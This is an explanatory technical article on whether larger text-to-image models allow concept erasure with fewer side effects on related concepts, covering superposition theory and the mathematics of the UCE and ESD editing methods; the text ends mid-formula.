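# Model size and concept entanglement in text-to-image models: does a larger model make targeted edits cleaner?

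## What is inside a text-to-image model, and what does it mean to edit one concept?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. The developers of Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Infinity, three families of such models, have published the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with the right hardware can change a model after its release. Often they want to remove something, such as a living painter's style, a celebrity's face or a kind of object. Researchers call this concept erasure, where a concept is anything a prompt can name and an image can show. Erasing one concept tends to make the model worse at depicting others.

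Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, used several published methods to erase "horse" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then prompted each edited model for horses, for scenes that suggest a horse without naming it, and for similar animals. ESD, a method that retrains some of the weights to steer away from the word, left a model that still drew good donkeys. But the model also drew horses in a fifth of the images whose prompts named one and in a third of those whose prompts only hinted at one, with words such as "jockey" and "racetrack". STEREO, a harsher method that also searches for other ways to produce the target, reduced those figures to zero and 7.5%, but its model lost the donkeys too. Across seven animals similar to horses, the ESD model kept 81% of the original model's success rate and the STEREO model kept 15%. Under STEREO, even unrelated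 concepts such as cactus and jellyfish fell to 27%.

The 15% is an average over pony, mare, donkey, zebra, stallion, foal and mule, with no separate score for donkey. Ponies, mares, stallions and foals are all horses, so part of the drop is intended. But the edit also damaged animals that are not horses. Even if the four horse terms had vanished completely, donkey, zebra and mule would average only about 34% of their former rate.

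In this example, horse is the target and donkey is a neighbour, a different concept that is close to the target in meaning or appearance. A targeted edit changes a trained model with the aim of altering only what it does with the target. Any other change in the model's behaviour is a side effect. The suspected cause of side effects is entanglement, an overlap in how the model represents two concepts, such that changing one changes the other.

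### From prompt to picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt first passes through a text encoder, which turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors guide the denoiser, the main network, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it over about 50 steps. The denoiser works on a compressed form of the image, called the latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

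To train the denoiser, developers compress a picture, add noise $\epsilon$ to it, and adjust the weights $\theta$ so as to shrink the error

$$\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_p) \|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ the noise level and $e_p$ the text vectors. Nothing in this formula rewards the network for keeping horse and donkey apart in its weights. It rewards good guesses about noise, and if one set of weights for four legs and fur helps with both animals, so much the better.

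Text reaches the image through cross-attention layers. At each of these layers every patch of the half-finished image produces a query vector, while every text token produces a key and a value:

$$K = e_p W_K, \qquad V = e_p W_V, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. The match between a query and a key determines how much of a token's value is passed to a patch. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are often edited because a word affects the denoiser only through them. However, all words share the same two matrices within a layer, which is one way an edit aimed at "horse" can also affect "donkey".

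Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL both use a U-Net as the denoiser, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and builds it up again. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX have dropped the U-Net for a transformer, the architecture behind language models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the developers' paper on the Stable Diffusion 3 family, describes the change. The transformer cuts the latent into patches, puts patch vectors and text vectors into one sequence, and gives each kind its own weights. The two meet in joint attention, for which *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the compact form

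$$K = [K_t; K_v], \qquad V = [V_t; V_v]$$

with the text's keys and values simply stacked on the image's. Patches read words, as before, but words now read patches as well. After each such step, as the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026) sets out, the block splits the result back into a text stream and an image stream and hands both to the next block.

In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same vector for "horse", so an editor can work out in advance what the word will contribute at each layer. Under joint attention, the vector changes from block to block and depends on the picture so far, which makes its contribution harder to predict. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with an editing method that first finds the layers responsible for a concept. The method did not work as designed on Stable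 Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and the researchers had to give it a different search step.

Wang and colleagues also used ESD to train different parts of SDXL and FLUX, though the training goal was the same. On SDXL, they trained the query, key, value and output matrices of the cross-attention layers, about 546 million weights. On FLUX, they trained only key and value matrices, about 1.08 billion weights, and froze the ones on the text side.

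Infinity, from ByteDance, is not a diffusion model at all. It is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each part of its output from the parts before. According to *Infinity* (2024), the model starts with a very coarse image and then predicts a series of corrections $R_1, \dots, R_K$ at finer and finer scales:

$$p(R_1, \dots, R_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(R_k \mid R_1, \dots, R_{k-1}, \Psi(t))$$

In this formula, $t$ is the prompt and $\Psi(t)$ is its text vectors. Infinity has no noise to remove, so a transformer does the work that a denoiser would do in a diffusion model. The transformer receives the text through cross-attention in every block. The way text enters the model is what editors care about most, and in this respect Infinity is more like the old Stable Diffusion than like FLUX.

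Text encoders also differ between models. *DiTailed* (2026) lists CLIP and T5, a language model from Google, as the encoders for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, while the newer Qwen-Image gets its text vectors from a model that handles both language and images. An editor can change the encoder itself or the layer that passes its output to the image network. Kumar and colleagues chose to edit this connecting layer because Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity all have one.

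### How large is "larger"?

The table gives the size of the main image network and leaves out the text encoder.

| Model | Parameters | Image network | How text enters | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.86 billion | U-Net | cross-attention | CLIP |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | U-Net | cross-attention | two CLIP-type encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 billion | transformer | joint attention | CLIP and T5 |
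| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | transformer | joint attention | CLIP and T5 |
| Infinity-2B | about 2 billion | autoregressive transformer | cross-attention | Flan-T5 |
| Infinity-8B | about 8 billion | autoregressive transformer | cross-attention | Flan-T5 |

The first two counts come from *SDXL*, by the model's developers, Podell, English and colleagues (2023). The 8 billion for Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes from a speed comparison in *Infinity* and matches the largest model in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper. The 12 billion for FLUX comes from Kumar and colleagues. Commercial systems are missing because outsiders cannot edit their weights and because, according to the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026), the large companies have shared fewer details about them.

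The models differ in design as well as parameter count. This is true even of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the closest pair among the diffusion models. Podell and colleagues attribute the threefold growth in the U-Net mainly to extra attention blocks and a wider text input. The older U-Net has one transformer block at each level. SDXL has none at the finest level, two at the next and ten at the third, and it drops the coarsest level. Its text vectors have 2,048 numbers instead of 768. Its text encoders have 817 million parameters in total, nearly as many as the entire older U-Net, and these are not included in the 2.6 billion reported for SDXL's U-Net.

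Much of SDXL's growth is therefore in depth (the number of layers in sequence) rather than width (the number of dimensions in a layer's activations). One explanation of entanglement is that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. If so, width should matter rather than depth. Width grows more slowly than parameter count even when developers scale width and depth in proportion. In the Stable Diffusion 3 family, the width is 64 times the number of blocks, so going from 24 blocks to 38 quadruples the parameters, from 2 to 8 billion, but increases the width only 1.6 times, from 1,536 to 2,432. Infinity's largest test model has 38 times as many parameters as its smallest (4.7 billion versus 125 million) but is only 3.5 times as wide.

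Training data also differs between models. Stable Diffusion 1.4's training set excluded images with a side under 512 pixels, whereas SDXL trained on small images too and took each image's original size as an input. For Stable Diffusion 3, sexual content was filtered out and another model wrote half of the captions. The other half were original captions because, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, a model trained only on machine-written captions might forget concepts that the captioning model had not learned. The choice of captions therefore directly affects which concepts a model learns and how well, regardless of parameter count. The same paper compared architectures on a single dataset and found that joint attention beat cross-attention on image quality and fit to the prompt.

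### Scoring an edit

Researchers score an edit by generating many images and using a classifier to identify what is in them. To illustrate the four common measures, suppose someone has erased the concept "horse" from a model and generates ten images for each test.

A model edited to remove horses is given ten prompts that name a horse, and a classifier still finds a horse in two of the images. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of these images without the target, here 80%. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of correct images when prompts ask for other objects, such as a dog, a castle or a bench. If nine of ten are correct, IRA is 90%. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same share for prompts that ask for styles, such as Cubism or watercolour. If seven of ten are correct, CRA is 70%. If the target were a style, IRA would cover the other styles and CRA would cover objects.

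Neighbour preservation (NP) also needs the unedited model. Ten donkey prompts gave eight recognisable donkeys before the edit and four after, so donkey scores 4/8, or 50. Zebra went from ten to nine and scores 90. NP is the average over the neighbours, here 70:

$$\text{NP} = \frac{100}{|N|} \sum_{c \in N} \frac{\text{accuracy on } c \text{ after the edit}}{\text{accuracy on } c \text{ before the edit}}$$

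where $N$ is the set of neighbours.

Each measure has a weakness. UA counts an erasure as successful whenever the classifier does not detect the target, so even a grey smear passes. IRA averages over a mix of objects, so if the model can no longer generate one of twenty but still generates the rest, the score falls by only about five points. NP is designed to catch that kind of loss, but its result depends on which concepts count as neighbours, as the mares and foals showed.

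IRA and CRA also don't account for how well a model performed before the edit, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. Before any edit, Kumar and colleagues' classifier recognised the requested style in 38.8% of Infinity-2B's images and 63.2% of Infinity-8B's. If an edit harmed neither model's other styles, the larger model would still score roughly 24 points higher on retained styles. The definition of IRA also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues compute it over neighbours and unrelated control concepts together, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues.

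The strength of the erasure also affects NP. The horse experiment used a single model with 860 million parameters, and NP was 81 under one method and 15 under another, so model size can't explain the 66-point gap. A comparison between a small and a large model can be just as misleading if the edit is stronger on one of them, because a weaker edit changes both the target and its neighbours less.

A fair test would need models that differ in size and as little else as possible. Such sets exist; *Infinity*, for example, describes five models, from 125 million to 4.7 billion parameters, trained with the same settings, and reports that image quality and fit to the prompt improved steadily with size. These measures assess how well a model draws what the user requests, and a model could improve on all of them while its concepts of horse and donkey stayed just as entangled. A separate question is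 whether a larger model lets someone change one concept with less damage to the others when architecture, training data, text encoder, editing method and strength of erasure are all held equal.

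## Why would a small network mix concepts, and would more room separate them?

If entanglement comes from packing too many features into a layer, a wider network should be able to spread them further apart. Researchers developed this theory on networks small enough to inspect completely and later compared parts of it with language models.

A layer of width $d$ produces a vector of $d$ activations. In the theory, a feature (a property of the input, such as fur or the colour red) is a direction in this $d$-dimensional space. When an image contains several features, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. If the directions are perpendicular, a later layer can detect one feature without picking up the others. But this space has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, and a model that draws animals, buildings, faces and painters'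 styles can use far more features than that.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea that a network can spread a concept over several units to work by Hinton and colleagues in 1986. Interest revived because of polysemantic neurons, which are single units that respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, would explain these neurons.

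### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network whose only task is to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ invented features, and the narrow layer $h$ has $d$ entries, fewer than $n$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ in $h$. To reconstruct the features, the network multiplies $h$ by the transpose of $W$, adds an adjustable offset $b$, and applies ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $x'$ is the reconstruction and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

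In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for storing five features of unequal importance. The researchers varied the sparsity, which is the share of the time that a feature is zero. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, an overlap between unrelated features that arises only because they have too few dimensions. A readout for one feature then picks up some of another.

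Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use two on-off features in a single dimension to show why sharing is worthwhile when features are sparse, despite this drawback. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. If a network stores only one and always guesses "off" for the other, the expected squared error is $p$. It could instead store one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. ReLU then recovers either feature when it appears alone. The readout fails only when both are on, because they cancel out, so the expected error is $2p^2$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is on 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. The ReLU is essential because no linear readout of the shared dimension can explain more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features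 are.

Elhage and colleagues varied the importance and sparsity of an extra feature. The best solution switched abruptly between leaving the feature out, letting it share a dimension, and giving it its own dimension.

Polysemantic neurons fit this account but do not prove it. If two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and the network loses no information. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights still placed several features on the same neuron, and training could leave them there. The survey therefore uses a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover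 each feature to a stated accuracy. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from lack of room.

If the horse and cactus directions are perpendicular but both involve the same neuron, switching off that neuron damages both concepts, while an edit along the horse direction can leave the cactus intact. More width would not necessarily stop the two concepts from sharing a neuron, and the edit along the horse direction would already be clean in the small model.

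The idea that size separates features is also somewhat circular. Elhage and colleagues work from a definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. Under it, a large enough model separates its features by assumption, so the prediction needs evidence from actual trained models.

### Dimensions as a budget

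Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked which features would get the available room. They defined the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, each corner of the pentagon has 2/5, and a feature that the network ignores has 0. The capacities add up to at most $d$. When the training error is at its minimum, giving a little more capacity to any feature that shares a dimension would reduce the error by the same amount. A very important feature reaches a full dimension before its benefit from more capacity falls to that level, and a very unimportant feature gets no capacity.

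For a small network that squares its activations instead of applying ReLU, the researchers solved the allocation exactly:

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Here $v_i$ is the feature's importance, and $\lambda$ is the value that makes the capacities add up to $d$. The kurtosis $k$ is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large, so it rises with sparsity. The formula holds for $k$ above 3. At or below 3, sharing dimensions brings no benefit, and the most important features each take a whole dimension.

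The table applies the formula to four features, with $k = 21$. This value of $k$ corresponds to features that are active about one time in twelve, if their strengths are spread evenly when active.

| Width | Importance 1 | Importance 0.5 | Importance 0.2 | Importance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

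When the network grows from two dimensions to three, the second feature stops overlapping with any other. The network also starts to represent a fourth feature, which the narrower networks ignored and which overlaps with the third. Extra room therefore separates existing features and lets the network represent new ones, and the overlap shifts to less important features. If text-to-image models behave similarly, a modest-sized model might already store a common concept cleanly, and making the model larger would mostly help separate rarer ones, such as the style of a little-known painter. An experiment that edits only famous concepts could miss this effect of model size.

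The calculation assumes that features occur independently of each other, but horses and fur do not. The researchers also found that the arrangement of features depends on the network's design. Elhage and colleagues' networks often formed many small groups of features, with overlap only inside each group, whereas the squaring network put all its overlapping features into one large group.

### How much overlap does width remove?

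If the directions of unrelated features were random, the typical overlap between them would depend only on width. Take two random vectors of length 1 and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along one of them. Their dot product is then a single coordinate of the second vector. Its $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average, and the typical size of the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

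This gives an overlap of about 0.036 at a width of 768, 0.022 at 2,048 and 0.016 at 4,096, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Text vectors have a width of 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2,048 in SDXL, so by this measure unrelated words could overlap about 39% less in SDXL.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. If 20 unrelated features are active at equal strength with random signs, they typically add a false signal of about 0.16 to another feature's readout at a width of 768, 0.10 at 2,048 and 0.07 at 4,096.

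Training can improve on random directions, but not by much when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For $n$ directions of length 1, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}$$

With 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions is at least 0.034, compared with 0.036 for random directions. An individual pair can still be exactly perpendicular, but other pairs must then overlap more.

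In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connected this geometry to the observation that larger language models make better predictions. They modified Elhage and colleagues' network so that some features occurred more often than others, and controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting called weight decay. With weak superposition, the network stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest, so the error depended on how often the ignored ones occurred. With strong superposition, it stored nearly all of them, and the error came mainly from overlaps. In this case, the error fell roughly as $1/d$ under several frequency patterns, as expected if it depends on squared overlaps of about $1/d$. It fell faster when a few features were much more frequent than the others.

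They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/d$. They also fitted the prediction error, or loss, with

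$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L_0$ is the part that model size does not affect, such as real uncertainty about the next word. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the size-dependent loss.

This is the best quantitative support for the view that wider models have less interference, but it falls well short of showing that they are easier to edit. None of the models generates images, and the overlap measurements cover only the final matrix. Shi and colleagues point out that the match in exponents does not establish what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. The measurement also treats tokens as features, and a language model's vocabulary is fixed before training, so it can't detect whether a wider model uses its room to learn more concepts.

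Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in the language models they studied, so their results do not imply that it disappears in large models. In their small networks, more superposition at the same width meant lower error, and they suggest encouraging it to make smaller models perform better. Training for good predictions can therefore favour superposition at every size, though each pair of features overlaps less as the width grows.

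These effects depend on width, which grows more slowly than parameter count. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that a transformer's parameter count grows roughly as depth times the square of width, so at a fixed count a wider model must be shallower. They trained language models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and estimated that the best depth grows as the parameter count to the power 0.46. Width would then grow roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.27, so a model with ten times the parameters would be 1.9 times as wide and have about 27% less random overlap. By the same estimate, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters in the Stable Diffusion 3 family would reduce overlap by about a fifth.

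Adding parameters without adding width might still help, because a network also has to compute with the features it stores. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks of fixed depth that handle on-off features, few of them active at once. A width that grows as $\log n$ is enough to store $n$ such features. But computing any chosen list of $n$ new features, each on only when two particular inputs are both on, requires a width that grows at least as $\sqrt{n \log n}$. A layer might therefore have ample room for the horse and donkey directions while the weights used to draw the two animals remain crowded. Measuring only the overlap in activations would not detect this crowding.

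### Interference and shared features

Unrelated features can overlap because a network has too little room, but related concepts overlap for a separate reason, which is that they share features. A horse and a cactus have little in common, so any overlap between them is probably interference. Horses and donkeys both have legs, fur, hooves and a mane, so training encourages a model to reuse what it learns about one animal when it draws the other.

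Suppose a model represents each animal as a common part $s$ plus a part of its own:

$$w_{\text{horse}} = a\,s + b\,u_{\text{horse}}, \qquad w_{\text{donkey}} = a\,s + b\,u_{\text{donkey}}$$

with $s$ and the two $u$ vectors random directions of length 1, and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The overlap between the animals is then $a^2$, plus or minus interference of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ or less. If $a^2$ is 0.6, widening the model from 768 to 4,096 dimensions reduces the uncertain part from about 0.03 to 0.01 and leaves the 0.6 untouched. Over the same change, the typical overlap between horse and cactus falls from 0.036 to 0.016, by more than half. The value 0.6 is only an illustration, but the conclusion holds for any substantial common part.

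Real overlap may be harder to classify. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always appear together. The networks placed these features at right angles when they had room and side by side when they had less. With less room still, they merged two features $a$ and $b$ into the average direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and lost the difference between them. A small image model might similarly learn one direction for "horse-like animal" and little else about horses and donkeys. That direction would look like a shared feature, but more width could split it.

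When features never appeared together, the networks tended to point them in opposite directions instead. Horse and donkey fit neither pattern well. Each animal's legs and fur nearly always appear together, but most pictures of one animal do not contain the other. The researchers also defined the features in advance, so the experiments can't show how a model would divide an animal into parts.

Related features can also end up close together for reasons other than lack of room. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlated features overlapped in a way that helped the network recover them, because evidence for one was also evidence for the other. Some overlap between related features may therefore be useful to the model, and training would be unlikely to remove it.

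### Would a larger model fill the added room?

Elhage and colleagues found that when features greatly outnumbered dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned, so each feature still occupied the same fraction of a dimension. If a narrow network stores its features as opposite pairs, a wider one stores more of these pairs, and each feature overlaps with its partner as much as before.

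The outcome is better if features spread out evenly, as the frequent ones roughly did in the networks of Liu and colleagues. If a model always learns ten features per dimension, the minimum typical overlap between two features still falls, from 0.034 at a width of 768 to 0.015 at 4,096. But each feature overlaps with five times as many others at the larger width, and its squared overlaps with them add up to at least 9 on average at both widths. An edit to one concept would do less damage to any other concept, but it would slightly damage a larger number of them.

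This would count as progress on a standard test, because the test uses the same list of concepts for every model and would leave out those that only the larger model had learned.

### Rival predictions for editing

If an edit weakens everything that lies along the target's direction, its side effects should depend on why other concepts overlap with that direction.

| Reason for the overlap | Concepts an edit should damage | Effect of more width |
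|---|---|---|
| Interference | unrelated concepts as well as neighbours, each slightly | damage shrinks |
| Neighbours merged for lack of room | neighbours, severely | damage falls once the model separates them |
| Shared features | neighbours, in proportion to what they share | little or no change |

Shared features could even make neighbouring concepts more vulnerable to an edit in a larger model. A larger model might build both animals from the same detailed features for coat, gait and anatomy, while a small one might have learned a crude donkey almost independently. The theory does not predict how often this would happen.

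The horse experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't separate these explanations. Interference could explain STEREO's damage to cactus and jellyfish, but strong retraining could also harm unrelated concepts in other ways. Results from a single model can't show which part of the damage would be smaller in a wider model.

A comparison across model sizes can help only if it scores neighbours and unrelated concepts separately. Suppose erasing "horse" from a small model makes 18 unrelated concepts 20% worse and two neighbours, including "donkey", 60% worse, for an average loss of 24%. If the same edit to a larger model makes the unrelated concepts only 10% worse but the neighbours still 60% worse, the average loss falls to 15% with no improvement for the neighbours.

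## How does changing shared weights for one concept alter others?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 applies the same matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to "horse" and "donkey", so an edit that changes the matrices' output for "horse" will usually change it for "donkey" too. The size of the change for "donkey" depends mainly on the angle between the two text vectors, and a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate it for the simplest edit.

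### Solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, developed UCE, a method that edits these matrices without any training. The editor supplies a list $E$ of concepts to erase, a replacement for each of them, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. To erase a painter's style, the replacement might be the word "art". The edit should give the painter's name the output that the old matrix gave "art", and leave the outputs for preserved concepts as they were. UCE therefore minimises

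$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \| W c_i - v_i^* \|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \| W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \|^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the text vector of a concept to erase, $v_i^*$ is the old output for its replacement, and $c_j$ is the text vector of a preserved concept. Let $C_E$ and $C_P$ be matrices whose columns are the text vectors to erase and to preserve, and let $V^*$ have the replacement outputs $v_i^*$ as its columns. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum directly:

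$$W = \big(V^* C_E^\top + W^{\text{old}} C_P C_P^\top\big)\big(C_E C_E^\top + C_P C_P^\top\big)^{-1}$$

The first bracket pairs each text vector with the output it should now produce, and the inverse corrects for overlaps between the text vectors. The same formula works for keys and values. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Short lists don't span it, so the researchers add one artificial preserved vector along each axis. Together, these added vectors penalize any change to the matrix, and *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) writes the penalty as $\lambda \| W - W^{\text{old}} \|^2$. TIME, an older method, had only this penalty to limit side effects. The penalty treats all directions alike, and Gandikota and colleagues warn that with it alone, an edit that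 makes doctors female could also affect teachers. The list $P$ lets the editor give extra protection to the concepts most at risk.

### One word and one matrix

Suppose the editor erases only "horse", preserves nothing by name, and makes the penalty $\lambda$ negligible. Let $c$ be the horse vector, scaled to length 1. The smallest change to $W$ that sends $c$ to a new output $v^*$ is

$$\Delta W = (v^* - Wc)\,c^\top$$

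Because $c^\top c = 1$, the edited matrix gives $Wc + (v^* - Wc) = v^*$, as intended. For any other text vector $c'$ of length 1, the output changes by

$$\Delta W c' = (v^* - Wc)(c^\top c') = \cos(c, c')\,(v^* - Wc)$$

The term $v^* - Wc$ is the target's displacement, the distance and direction that its output moves. Every other concept's output moves in the same direction, by a fraction of that distance equal to the concept's cosine similarity with the target.

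A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, with "horse" at $(1, 0)$ and "donkey" at $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the editor sends "horse" to an output of zero, then

$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output for "donkey" drops from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 0.6)$. The donkey loses everything it had in the horse direction and keeps the rest.

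The formula does not include the width of the text vectors, so a neighbour with a cosine of 0.8 takes 80% of the displacement whether the vectors have 768 dimensions or 4,096. An unrelated concept with a typical random overlap takes 3.6% at a width of 768 and 2.2% at 2,048. A wider encoder would therefore reduce the effect of editing "horse" on "cactus", but not on "donkey", unless it also placed "donkey" at a larger angle to "horse".

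The denoiser's parameter count matters even less at this step. The text encoder sets the angle between the two vectors, and UCE does not edit the encoder. Two denoisers of very different sizes that use the same encoder would start from the same cosine of 0.8, so the same share of the edit would carry over to "donkey" in both. Extra parameters could help only in the layers that process the changed output. Under joint attention, the angle could also change from block to block.

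These shares also describe the output of one matrix, not the finished image. A changed key acts through the softmax, and later layers may amplify or absorb a change. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, measured changes in value outputs after 100 edits. For everyday captions, UCE changed these outputs slightly less than their own method did, yet UCE's images were far worse.

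How much an edit changes other concepts depends on the length of the displacement as well as the cosine. A replacement very different from the target moves the target further, and other concepts shift proportionally more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SELECT* by varying only the type of replacement for ten targets. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target more strongly than overlapping ones, but they also did the most damage, both to close concepts and across a wider pool. The best balance between suppression and damage came from a replacement in the same category that lacks the target's defining features, as "cow" might be for "horse". Concepts close to the target were also damaged more than random ones, as the cosine rule predicts.

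### Training the model away from a word

Much of the same team had earlier developed ESD, which changes the weights gradually. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from a goal about probabilities:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. The more clearly an image $x$ shows the concept $c$, the less likely the edited model should be to produce it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect.

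To turn this goal into training, the editor makes two copies of the model and freezes one. At each step, the copy in training partly denoises an image for the prompt "horse". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, with the prompt and without it. The difference between the two predictions is the word's contribution, and the training target subtracts it:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

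If the frozen copy predicts 5 at some point of the latent without the prompt and 7 with it, the prompt contributes +2. With $\eta = 1$, the new target is 3, so the trained copy learns a contribution of −2. The researchers repeat this for 1,000 steps and need only pictures the model makes itself.

Nothing in this target refers to donkeys or any other concept, which *CRCE* (2025) identifies as ESD's main weakness. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes $W_V$ by a sum of terms $g\,c_k^\top$, where $c_k$ is the vector of one token in the prompt and $g$ is the error signal for that token's value. Each term has the same form as the one-word UCE edit, so the value for "donkey" again changes in proportion to its overlap with the words in the prompt. This proportionality is only approximate in practice because ESD uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately.

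The side effects depend heavily on which weights the editor trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the other layers of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from many other artists. They explain the difference with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which links patches of the image, contributed in both cases.

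ESD-x has a corresponding weakness. Much of its effect depends on the prompt naming the concept, so the concept can return when a prompt only hints at it, as horses did in the ESD model when prompts mentioned a "jockey" or a "racetrack".

### From one edit to a hundred

A share of 3.6% is small, but an editor may need to remove many concepts. If the edits have equally long displacements and random overlaps with an unrelated concept, their contributions partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 100 edits, the total is about $0.036 \times 10 = 0.36$ of one displacement at a width of 768, and 0.22 at 2,048. By this estimate, the wider text space would take 267 edits to reach the same total that the narrower one reaches after 100.

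This estimate is optimistic because real text vectors are not random. An encoder learns them from language, and their average is often not zero, so they share a common part that more width would not remove. If this common part gives every pair of concepts a cosine of 0.2, the contributions all have the same sign. After 100 edits, they add up to 2 displacements if the edits push in unrelated directions and 20 if they push in the same direction.

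Edits often do push in similar directions because they share a replacement, such as "person" for every celebrity. Wu and colleagues analysed this case by writing each one-word edit as $\alpha_i \beta_i^\top$. The vector $\beta_i$ determines which text vectors trigger the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the output moves. For a prompt vector $c$ unrelated to any target, the squared change after $N$ edits is

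$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (c^\top \beta_i)(\alpha_i^\top \alpha_j)(\beta_j^\top c)$$

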